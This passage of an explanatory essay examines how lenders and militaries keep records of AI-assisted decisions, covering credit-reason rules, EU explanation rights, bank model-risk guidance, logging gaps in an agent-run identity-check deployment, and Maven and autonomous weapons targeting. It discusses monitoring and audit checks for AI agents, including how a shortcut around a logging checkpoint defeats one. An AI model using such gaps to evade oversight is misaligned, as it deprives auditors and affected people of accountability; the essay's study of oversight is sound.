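The applicant has both high utilisation and a short history. With two factors there are only two possible orders, so each change gets a weight of one half:

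φ_utilisation = ½ × [(0.16 − 0.10) + (0.30 − 0.14)] = 0.11

φ_history = ½ × [(0.14 − 0.10) + (0.30 − 0.16)] = 0.09

The two shares add up to 0.20, the whole difference between her risk and the baseline. High utilisation alone would add 0.06, and a short history alone would add 0.04. The remaining 0.10 comes from the combination, and the formula splits it equally between the two.

A lender could use these shares to rank its reasons, with utilisation first, but the applicant couldn't use them to work out what would happen if she changed something. Utilisation's share is 0.11, yet paying down her cards to the baseline level would cut her risk by 0.16, from 0.30 to 0.14. If the lender accepts anyone with a risk of up to 0.15, that would get her the loan. A longer history with the same card balances would leave her at 0.16, and the lender would still refuse her, even though history's share is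 0.09, close to utilisation's.

With average points as the baseline, the formula gives exactly the scorecard shortfalls in the earlier table, because each factor adds the same number of points regardless of the order in which the factors are added. Shapley values therefore naturally extend the official method to models that don't simply add points. They also have the same weakness, since a different baseline can produce different reasons.

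The CFPB's commentary doesn't mention Shapley values. It accepts any method that produces results "substantially similar" to those of its two examples, but it doesn't explain how to judge similarity when the factors interact. A model with 20 factors has more than a million combinations of applicant and baseline values, so software often estimates the shares instead of calculating them exactly. Correct arithmetic doesn't guarantee that these estimates reflect what a complex model did.

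### What the 2026 rule changed

In April 2026, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changed what an applicant can do with a reason that suggests discrimination by ending the regulation's recognition of disparate impact. Under that principle, a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful if it falls much more heavily on a protected group and the lender can't justify it. Regulation B, which used to state that Congress had intended this "effects test" to apply to credit, now states that the Act does not provide for it.

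Suppose a lender marks down everyone who has lived at their address for less than three years, and as a result refuses 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 15% from another. Under the old text, the refused applicants could argue that the lender had to justify the policy, whatever its motives. Under the new text, they would need to show that the lender designed or applied the address factor as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of their ethnicity. A notice that gives "length of residence" as the reason helps somewhat with the first argument but hardly at all with the second, because it doesn't reveal the lender's intentions.

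The bureau reasoned that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination laws, and that the old rule depended on legislative history. But that history is fairly strong. A 1976 Senate report, which the bureau quotes in its new rule, said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. It has recognised disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, so a refused mortgage applicant may be able to bring a claim under that law.

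The rule did not change section 1002.9, and the CFPB determined that the rule created no new or revised disclosure duties. Under the revised commentary, a lender that rejects someone as ineligible for a special credit programme must still notify them as section 1002.9 requires. An applicant can still use the notice to correct an error or prepare a better application.

Another rule reduces what outsiders can learn about refusals. On 1 May 2026 the bureau removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. A refused business owner may still learn the bank's reasons, but without that data it is much harder for researchers to find out whether banks give different reasons to different groups.

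The National Fair Housing Alliance, the non-profit Rise Economy, the consultancy BLDS and the firm SolasAI sued over the April rule on 27 May. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the CFPB's authority, and that the bureau did not follow the required procedures. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also challenge the appointment of the bureau's acting director as a separate ground for striking the rule down.

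The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on 21 July and applies to lenders until a court decides otherwise. The Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the loser will appeal and that the case may well reach the Supreme Court, where a majority may side with the bureau.

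### European rights to an explanation

European law gives a refused borrower fewer automatic disclosures than American law but lets her question the decision more closely. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the applicant has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. If the lender relies on the contract or consent, the borrower can give her own view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

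For years it was unclear whether these rights covered credit agencies, which calculate scores but don't lend. In one case, a lender refused an applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, the main German agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

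The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". Otherwise, the court reasoned, the lender would owe the applicant an explanation it couldn't give, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would owe her nothing. The judgment therefore places the duty on the company that has the information. The parties can still argue about how strongly a particular lender relied on the score.

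In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the court settled more of what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a formula or algorithm nor a long description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

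Such an answer can be more useful than a list of factors. In the two-factor example, the lender could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with lower card balances, but not with a longer history alone. A US notice need only name the two factors. But American lenders must tell applicants the reasons, or at least that they have a right to them, without being asked. The Deutsche Kreditbank customer asked and still received only general information, though that was before the court had decided either case.

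The court also limited the trade-secrets defence. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. National law can't rule out access in every case involving a trade secret. This compromise seems sensible, since a regulator can check a formula that an applicant could not use and a competitor would like to copy. But the process is slow, and few people will go through it for a €10 phone contract, although the same score may count against them when they apply for something more expensive.

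The revised consumer credit directive is one of two newer laws that apply even when a person makes the final decision. It applies from 20 November 2026 through national laws and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If the lender's assessment of an applicant involves automated processing of personal data, she can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and for a person to review the decision. If the lender refuses her a loan, it has to tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

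Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of a decision based on the output of a high-risk system, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the directive and the GDPR will often apply instead. Article 86 may matter most for mortgages, where an employee usually signs off a decision that a score has shaped.

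| Law | Decisions covered | What the applicant can ask for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied; usually human intervention and a chance to contest | May 2018 |
| Consumer credit directive | Consumer loan assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation; human review | 20 November 2026 |
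| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on high-risk systems, including credit scoring | The AI system's role; the main elements of the decision | Arguable before 2 December 2027 |

The date Article 86 starts to apply is open to dispute. The article is separate from the high-risk duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed. But it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, and a lender could argue that this definition doesn't bind lenders until the postponed rules apply.

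### Colorado's attempt

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, brings American law closer to the European approach. It covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, including loans. After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The applicant can then ask the company to correct wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

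Federal law gives a refused borrower the reasons and lets her dispute errors with a credit agency, but it doesn't oblige the lender to look at her application again. If she finds the wrong start date for her job, she could use Colorado's law to have it corrected and ask for a new decision. Lenders have some room to refuse under the words "commercially reasonable", particularly on small loans, where a review by an employee may cost more than the lender would earn.

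The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft rules cover both this act and the chatbot law, but a court order restricts enforcement for now. The order matters more than it would under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because the Colorado act leaves enforcement to the attorney general. If a lender ignored a request for review, the applicant could not sue under the act to get a reply, and the lender might face no immediate consequence.

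## The case that a lender must be able to reconstruct its decisions

A refused borrower can check whether the lender's stated reasons fit her circumstances, but not whether the model works. Suppose a software update makes a model treat every blank income field as zero. Each affected applicant gets a notice citing low income, which is the factor the model actually scored. Someone would have to compare many files to notice the fault. Bad approvals are even harder to spot from outside, because a borrower who gets a loan she can't afford receives no notice.

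Bank supervisors, the officials who examine banks for safety and compliance, therefore want records of the model as well as the decision. In their view, a bank must document, test and monitor each model, and be able to reconstruct what the model did in a particular case. Banks call most of this work model risk management.

### How a bank manages a model

The most detailed American description is in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance has lapsed, but its steps are still the clearest introduction to the practice. It identifies two main sources of model risk: errors in the model, and the use of a sound model for something it wasn't designed to do. A bank has the second problem if it builds a scorecard from homeowners' records and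 then applies it to students.

The bank first enters the scorecard in an inventory of all its models, recording the scorecard's purpose, inputs, restrictions, last update, responsible staff and validation dates. If a credit agency changes how it reports late payments, the bank needs the inventory to find every model that uses that data. The developers also document the design, data and assumptions in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates and where it fails.

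Validation comes next, generally by people who neither built the model nor use it and who have no stake in the result. They question the choice of factors, compare the model with alternatives and change the inputs slightly to see whether the score jumps. They need the competence to find faults and enough influence to get them fixed. A good test of their influence, suggested in the 2011 guidance, is whether the bank has changed models because they objected. The managers who use a model are weaker critics because they seldom challenge results that favour them.

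Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happened. Suppose the scorecard predicted that 4% of a group of 2,000 borrowers would default. That is 80 people, and if the defaults are independent of one another, the standard deviation is

√(2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 8.8

About 95% of the time, the number of defaults should fall between 63 and 97. If 115 people default, bad luck is unlikely to be the cause, and the bank should look for a missing factor or a change in its borrowers. In a recession many people default for the same reason, so the true range is wider and the validators must use judgement.

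This comparison leaves out good borrowers whom the bank wrongly refused, because the bank learns only whether the people it lent to repaid. Records of overrides help a little. Under the 2011 guidance, banks should track cases in which staff overrule a model, and if the staff consistently do better, the model probably needs revision.

The last step is change control. Only approved people may change the model's code, and the bank logs every change so that an auditor can check it. Material changes go back to the validators. Internal auditors then check that staff did all this on time and that the inventory is complete.

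### What the 2026 guidance changed

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) contains the full text.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All that the two issuing agencies supervised, with allowance for size and complexity | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets; some smaller ones with significant model risk |
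| Validators | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | Rigour counts for more than organisational structure; critics still need "sufficient independence" |
| Review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Inventory | Models in use, under development or recently retired | Models in use or under development |
| Documentation | Enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate" |
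| Code changes | Log all of them for audit | No equivalent |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

The new guidance also has less force. SR 11-7 was never a regulation, but it told banks what they "should" do to meet supervisors' expectations. Under SR 26-2, examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

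There is a reasonable case for the change, because reviewing every model yearly takes up validators' time on models that hardly matter, and SR 26-2 lets banks concentrate on the material ones. But materiality under SR 26-2 depends on a model's importance to the bank. A model for small personal loans could rank low because the portfolio is small, even though an applicant who is wrongly refused might lose her flat.

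Two of the less prominent changes in SR 26-2 make it less certain that a bank can reconstruct an old decision. By the time a borrower complains, the bank may have retired the model that refused her, and the guidance no longer lists retired models as part of the inventory. It also no longer calls for a log of code changes. Large banks will probably keep both records, since they already have the systems and need evidence for lawsuits, but if one stops, an examiner now has less guidance to cite.

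A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and directs banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls. If an agent gathers an applicant's data and passes it to an ordinary scorecard, SR 26-2 covers the scorecard but not the agent. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in *American Banker*, complained that bankers were left to work out agentic AI for themselves. According to the consultancy KPMG, the agencies intend to ask the industry for information about such systems. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

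### What state examiners will ask

State regulators have begun to address some of what the federal agencies left out. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, their national association, released a framework for examining how banks and non-bank lenders use AI, including generative and agentic AI. According to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026), an examiner starts with scoping questions and a list of documents to request, then reviews the firm's governance and its inventory of AI uses. An optional worksheet helps the examiner decide which uses need a closer look. Supplements for non-bank lenders cover vendors, model risk and consumer protection.

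The framework draws on existing material, including a financial-services version of the US standards institute's AI risk framework. That version includes a questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI, a matrix of risks and controls, and two guides (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) advises firms that use AI agents or other companies' AI tools to expect extra scrutiny.

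The framework creates no new duties, and each state decides how much of it to use. Alabama's banking department told state-chartered banks in a letter on 4 November that examiners would draw on it from 2027, as National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations* (2026) reports. The department recommended that banks compare their AI policies and inventories with the framework beforehand. The framework's questions may have some effect even without a new rule, because a lender that can't list its AI systems will struggle to persuade an examiner that it controls them.

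### How long the law requires records to last

The EU AI Act divides logging duties between the provider, which supplies a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) traces these duties for AI agents in finance. Under Article 12, the provider must build the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make the system's operation traceable, help identify risks, and support monitoring by both provider and deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the lender, to keep the logs for at least six months.

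Article 19 requires the provider to keep logs under its control for the same minimum period. Banks must keep the logs as part of the documents that financial services law already requires, so other rules may require them to keep the logs longer. For credit scoring, these duties start in December 2027.

Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, American lenders must keep applications for 25 months, usually counted from the date they notify the applicant. But if a computer makes the decision mechanically from data that the lender entered, the lender may keep only those data, not the complete written application, and the comment doesn't require the lender to keep the model.

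Neither the European nor the American retention rule guarantees that a lender can reconstruct a decision when a borrower complains a year later. A European log kept for the six-month minimum may be gone. An American lender will still have the inputs but could have overwritten the model, in which case nobody can recalculate the score. In the United States, the duty to give accurate reasons is a stronger argument for keeping a full record, because a lender that can't reconstruct a decision will find it hard to defend the reasons it gave.

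### Rebuilding one loan after a year

Suppose a freelance designer applies online for an $8,000 loan. The lender's agent, which runs on another company's language model, orders her credit report, reads her income from her bank statements, looks up the lending policy and sends the figures to a scorecard. She scores 118, below the pass mark of 130, and the lender refuses her, citing insufficient income. A year later, after a second refusal, she complains that the lender missed half her earnings. To find out whether she is right, the lender needs the following records.

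| Record to save | Question it answers a year later |
|---|---|
| Her application as she submitted it | Did she enter the wrong figure? |
| The credit report and bank statements as the agent received them | What did they show that day, before later updates? |
| The figures the agent took from them | Did the agent misread her income? |
| The exact language model version, its settings and the lender's instructions to it | Which other applicants' statements did the same set-up read? |
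| The scorecard's version, code and pass mark | Does the same calculation still give 118? |
| The policy's version and approval date | Was that rule in force? |
| Every tool request and response, with times and one case number | What happened, in what order, and is anything missing? |
| The reasons and the averages used to select them | Did the notice give the principal reasons? |
| Any employee's review, what the screen showed and any override | Who made the decision, and on what information? |
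| The notice as sent | What did the lender tell her? |

The lender can run the scorecard again, because it owns the code and the same inputs always give the same score. It may not be able to reproduce the language model's output, because the provider may have withdrawn that version, and even the same version can produce different text from the same input. The lender therefore has to save the model's output at the time.

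The exact version is still worth recording, because it lets the lender search for other people in the same position. If the agent counted only one of the designer's two regular clients, it may have made the same mistake with other freelancers. The lender can then correct their files too, even if they never complained.

A lender can make its decisions easier to reconstruct by having the AI agent collect the data and the scorecard make the decision. The lender can then rerun everything except the collection of a handful of figures, which an employee can check against the applicant's bank statements. If the agent weighs the evidence and decides, the lender may still not know why it refused the applicant, even if it saves everything the agent read and wrote. The full file also contains the bank statements, so the lender should restrict access to it and delete it once the retention period and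 any dispute are over.

### What ordinary agent logs left out

Guda and his co-authors, whose study first appeared in June 2026, draw on their experience deploying agents for an American consumer credit product. The agents ran "know your customer" checks, in which a lender confirms an applicant's identity, and then passed, referred or rejected each case. The earlier mix of manual work and fixed rules handled about 100 cases a day and took a median of two to three days per case. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day, and the rest went to employees, who took up to a week.

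The agent frameworks in this deployment kept logs that were good enough for debugging, but none produced, without extra work, a record of a single decision that could support an adverse action notice. The main fault was that the logs of agents' tool calls did not include the case number, so an auditor who started from a rejected applicant could not reliably find the document searches and policy checks for that case. The team made every tool accept and pass on the number, which meant changing and retesting each one. Guda and colleagues report that internal auditors could then rebuild the chain of tool calls for any case from its number alone.

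In another failure, the agents kept applying an outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the new text was still waiting for an employee's approval. Internal auditors found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The paper describes the approval step as the cause of the failure in one passage and as part of the remedy in another, so the order of events is unclear.

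From this experience the team designed an automatic check that each case must pass before the system issues a decision:

Φ(c) = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ ∧ C₄ ∧ C₅

Here c is the case, ∧ means "and", and Φ(c) is true only if all five conditions hold:

- C₁: every event carries the case number, and none is missing.
- C₂: the agent used only the tools its role allows.
- C₃: the policy was approved and in force.
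- C₄: the language model received only data stripped of personal identifiers.
- C₅: someone can rebuild the tools, policy, redaction and factors behind the decision.

Guda and colleagues prove that their checking program returns "complete" exactly when all five hold; otherwise the case goes to a person. The proof assumes that every tool call passes through a single checkpoint. If an engineer writes a shortcut around it, the log won't record the call and the program may still return "complete". They also acknowledge that a complete record can contain a wrong decision. And C₅ does not include the language model's version, so the designer's case could pass even though the lender had no way to find the other freelancers.

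The evidence for the main finding is thin. It comes from one deployment, described by people who worked on it, and the audit records are confidential. The paper doesn't name the agent frameworks or give the number of cases that auditors rebuilt. Outsiders can test the published code, but it runs on synthetic data. Checking an identity is also a narrower task than judging creditworthiness. I still find the result believable, because there's no particular reason general-purpose agent software would produce what American credit law requires. But one deployment can't show how common the problem is.

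The deployment also turned away about one in nine legitimate applicants because they had only one working contact channel and the security check required two. Most had lost access to an old email address. They never entered the system, so they got no case number, and an auditor could reconstruct every case in the log without learning that these applicants existed.

### Whether the paperwork brings understanding

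A sceptic could say that a bank can fill in an inventory, commission a validation report and store millions of log entries that nobody reads, and still not understand why its model refuses people. For complex models, the sceptic is partly right. In *Managing explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, accept that current explanation methods have serious shortcomings. They suggest that supervisors might let banks trade some explainability for better performance, provided the banks manage the added risk. SR 26-2 similarly lets validators compare a model with others when its theory is hard to assess.

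But a lender can find many faults without understanding a model's inner workings. It can see, for example, that 115 people defaulted when the model predicted 80. An employee can compare the designer's statements with the income figure the agent extracted and find the error in a few minutes. The records are useful only if someone with authority reads them and acts, so it is better to judge a bank's validators by the models they changed than by the length of their reports.

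The sceptic's point is stronger for wrongful refusals, because the repayment figures don't cover people the bank turned down. A bank could learn more by lending to a small random sample of people whom the model would refuse, but that costs money, and some of those borrowers would end up with debts they couldn't pay. Complaints are a cheaper way to find wrongful refusals. If an applicant reads her notice and proves that the income figure is wrong, the bank gains evidence that its repayment data can't supply, as long as the complaints department passes it to the people who validate the model.

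## The case that a commander must be able to answer for an AI-assisted strike

The case for keeping detailed records of AI-assisted strikes rests partly on the fact that a commander can't undo a strike on the wrong building, whereas a lender can reverse a wrongful refusal. It also rests on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Whether an attack was lawful depends largely on what the commander knew beforehand and how he weighed it, so nobody can tell whether he obeyed the law if that information and judgment can't be recovered.

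### What the law asks before an attack

Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies these duties to whoever plans or decides on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the basic duties.

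Courts apply these duties to the facts as the commander saw them at the time. In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose troops had burned most of the houses in Norway's far north to slow a Soviet advance that never came. The judges thought he might have been wrong about the danger, but acquitted him of that charge because he had made an honest judgment based on how the situation appeared to him. They needed evidence of how it had appeared to reach that verdict. In an AI-assisted strike, part of that evidence is what the commander saw on a screen, which may have changed an hour later.

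Whether a commander can justify a strike can depend on the date of the information behind it. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contrasts tanks and warships, which are military by nature, with things that are military only because of how they are used. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target at noon but back in ordinary use by the time the missile arrives. An undated report that the bus carries soldiers is therefore almost useless, as was an old entry on the school at Minab.

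This argument has a gap, because Article 57 doesn't require commanders to write anything down. A commander who checks a target carefully but keeps no notes has still complied. The need for a record comes from enforcement, which depends on evidence. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches and bring them before a court, and commanders must prevent and punish violations by their subordinates.

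A commander's need to answer for an AI-assisted strike is a strong reason to keep a record when a headquarters staff plans the strike over hours or days. The reason is weaker for a ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile, because the law expects only feasible checks. Even then, a machine can save the sensor data without slowing the crew down.

### An invented strike on a warehouse

Suppose software flags a warehouse as a rocket store, and a colonel approves a strike on it that takes place at 14:10 on 14 May. A usable record might contain the following.

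| Entry | Invented content | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, with source and date | Drone video of 3 May; informant's report of 22 April | Whether the building was still a military objective |
| Model version and output | Detector 4.2: "rocket storage", confidence 0.91 | What the software contributed; which other targets the same version nominated |
| Human checks | Analyst watched the video and compared it with a map from 2024 | Whether staff did everything feasible to verify the target |
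| Expected civilian harm | Up to 3 deaths at night, up to 25 by day | Whether a different time or weapon would have spared people |
| Expected military advantage | Destruction of about 40 rockets | What the colonel weighed the deaths against |
| Legal advice | Lawful at night, if new video confirms the rockets are still there | Whether the colonel followed it |
| Approval | Colonel's name; 14 May, 13:40; a copy of the screen | Who decided, and on what information |
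| Result | Weapon, aim point, time, later damage assessment | Whether the strike matched the approval |

An investigator could find the main failures here without knowing how the detector works. The lawyer advised a night strike after a fresh look at the building, but the colonel approved a daytime strike based on 11-day-old video.

The confidence score is the entry that a hurried reader is most likely to misunderstand. It measures how strongly the image matched what the detector had learned to call rocket storage, which is different from the chance that the warehouse holds rockets. Suppose that one warehouse in 50 in the district does hold them, and that the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. The chance that a flagged warehouse holds rockets is then

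(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

Nearly three in four flagged warehouses would not be real targets, even though the detector is fairly accurate. The record should therefore include the detector's error rates from tests in similar places and an estimate of how common real targets are. An informant's report can greatly raise the odds that a flagged warehouse is a real target, but only if it is independent. If the analyst sent the drone there because of the informant and then interpreted the video with the report in mind, the two sources are weaker evidence than they appear.

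Nobody can rerun the colonel's judgment as a lender reruns a scorecard, because rockets and civilian lives have no common unit. A record can preserve at most the military gain and civilian harm he expected, and a sentence or two on why he thought the harm was not excessive. An investigator still has to decide whether a reasonable commander could have reached that view. The record should also show when the colonel wrote his explanation, because he may well improve it if he writes it after the strike.

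### Software that recommends and weapons that select

The warehouse detector is part of a decision-support system, so a person chose whether to attack. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets itself once someone activates it. Anews notes that the person who launches one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

When a weapon chooses its own targets, the commander can answer only for what he knew at launch. A record of the strike would need to include the area and time limits he set, the kinds of target he allowed, the civilians he expected in the area and the test results he relied on. It would also need the weapon's sensor data from before the strike, which may not survive. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that reportedly chooses its own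 targets and can operate where jamming blocks radio control. A munition that explodes on its target destroys any log on board, and if it is out of radio contact, it can't transmit the log first.

Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each target. The record of an Altius strike would therefore have to state whether an operator approved the target or the drone acted by itself.

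Semi-autonomous weapons are a middle category. Under Pentagon policy, they may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, and how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the drones then hit something unlawful. A record of where the formation was and when he selected it would show how far the drones had departed from his decision, though it wouldn't settle the legal question.

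### Maven and the 3.6 seconds

The best-known American decision-support system is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to have software pick out objects in drone video. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks the objects its software recognises, and lets staff take a target from nomination to strike. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that such software had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on a single day. She said a person checked every step that involved AI.

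Newer tools add text to the map. Anthropic supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. If a language model summarises the intelligence on a building, staff have to save the summary itself, for the same reason a lender has to save what its agent wrote.

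Critics of such systems worry most about speed. If software makes 1,000 recommendations an hour and one person reviews them all, she has

3,600 seconds / 1,000 = 3.6 seconds

for each. The figure of 1,000 goes back to the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested Maven in a series of exercises. In a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco described the corps' goal of making 1,000 good decisions on the battlefield in an hour.

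The division leaves out several facts. The corps was describing an aim for a large unit, so the number doesn't show how fast officers worked in Iraq or Iran. It includes decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one, and a dismissal needs less care. A team also shared the work. Probasco reported that about 20 people using Maven could do what had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people divide 1,000 decisions, each decision gets 72 seconds. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must each look at every target, the average falls to 24 seconds per person.

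Even an average of 72 seconds per target leaves little time to check the age of a video, look for a school next door and estimate how many people are inside. But an average can mislead in both directions, because staff may have studied one target for weeks before it reached the queue and another for no time at all. A time-stamped record of who opened which file, and for how long, would show how much time staff spent on a particular strike, which can't be calculated from hourly totals.

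### What an approval proves

Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In June, the Pentagon had said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a later version of the Bloomberg report.

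An approval entry proves that someone with the colonel's login pressed a button at 13:40, but not that he noticed the date of the video, had time to ask for a new one, or would have felt able to refuse. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them adequately, which is called automation bias.

A long series of approvals is more informative than a single one. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong and a careful officer would catch half of the wrong ones. She would then reject about one in 40. The chance that she approves 200 in a row is

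(39/40)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about one in 160. If the log contains such a run, her superiors should ask whether she is really checking. There may be an innocent answer, for example that the targets were all tanks in open desert. But they can ask only if the log includes the recommendations that she rejected as well as those that led to a strike.

The person who presses an approval button can also be blamed unfairly. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent. If the record names the colonel but omits what the screen showed him, he will look responsible for an error that began with an analyst, a database or a supplier. A fuller record would help an honest commander defend himself, as the evidence about Norway helped Rendulic. Officers may therefore have more reason than their superiors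 to want these records.

### American policy up to 2023

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One of them, that AI should be "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, and requires methods, data sources and documentation to be transparent and auditable. In practice, the principle mostly concerns how the Pentagon builds and runs a system. An engineer could satisfy it with good design documents even if nobody saved the data behind a given strike.

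A 2021 memo added six tenets of responsible AI. They mainly stress oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz directed a congressional audit that found uneven compliance this October. She pointed out that the tenets appear in a memo, not a department instruction.

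Directive 3000.09 has more force. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily and get clear feedback on the weapon's status. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for urgent military need.

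On explanation, the directive requires only that staff be able to explain the technology, which they could do with a general account of how a detector finds vehicles. The weapon doesn't have to give a reason for each target. The explanation is meant for people who work for the Pentagon or alongside it, and nobody outside has a right to it. The directive also doesn't list what data to save from an individual strike, though it does provide for collecting data from weapons in service so that testers can check whether later changes have made them less safe.

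In one respect, however, the directive supports those who think records matter more when the stakes are higher. It requires technology to be auditable and explainable to the extent "appropriate" and in keeping with the potential consequences of an unintended attack. A weapon that could kill a crowd should therefore be easier to audit than one that could damage only an empty truck.

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. That probably leaves out much of what Maven does, since software that ranks buildings on a map does not fire a weapon. The boundary is debatable, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to point out potential targets to an operator. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects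 targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap, because if Maven is outside the directive, the Pentagon's clearest demand for explainable technology covers the missile but not the software that recommended its target.

The Pentagon has shown that it can write a specific record-keeping rule for AI. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires its software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The stated purpose is to make AI-driven components traceable. The instruction applies to code, but a rule for target nominations could begin with the same three items.

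### Doctrine and the June memorandum

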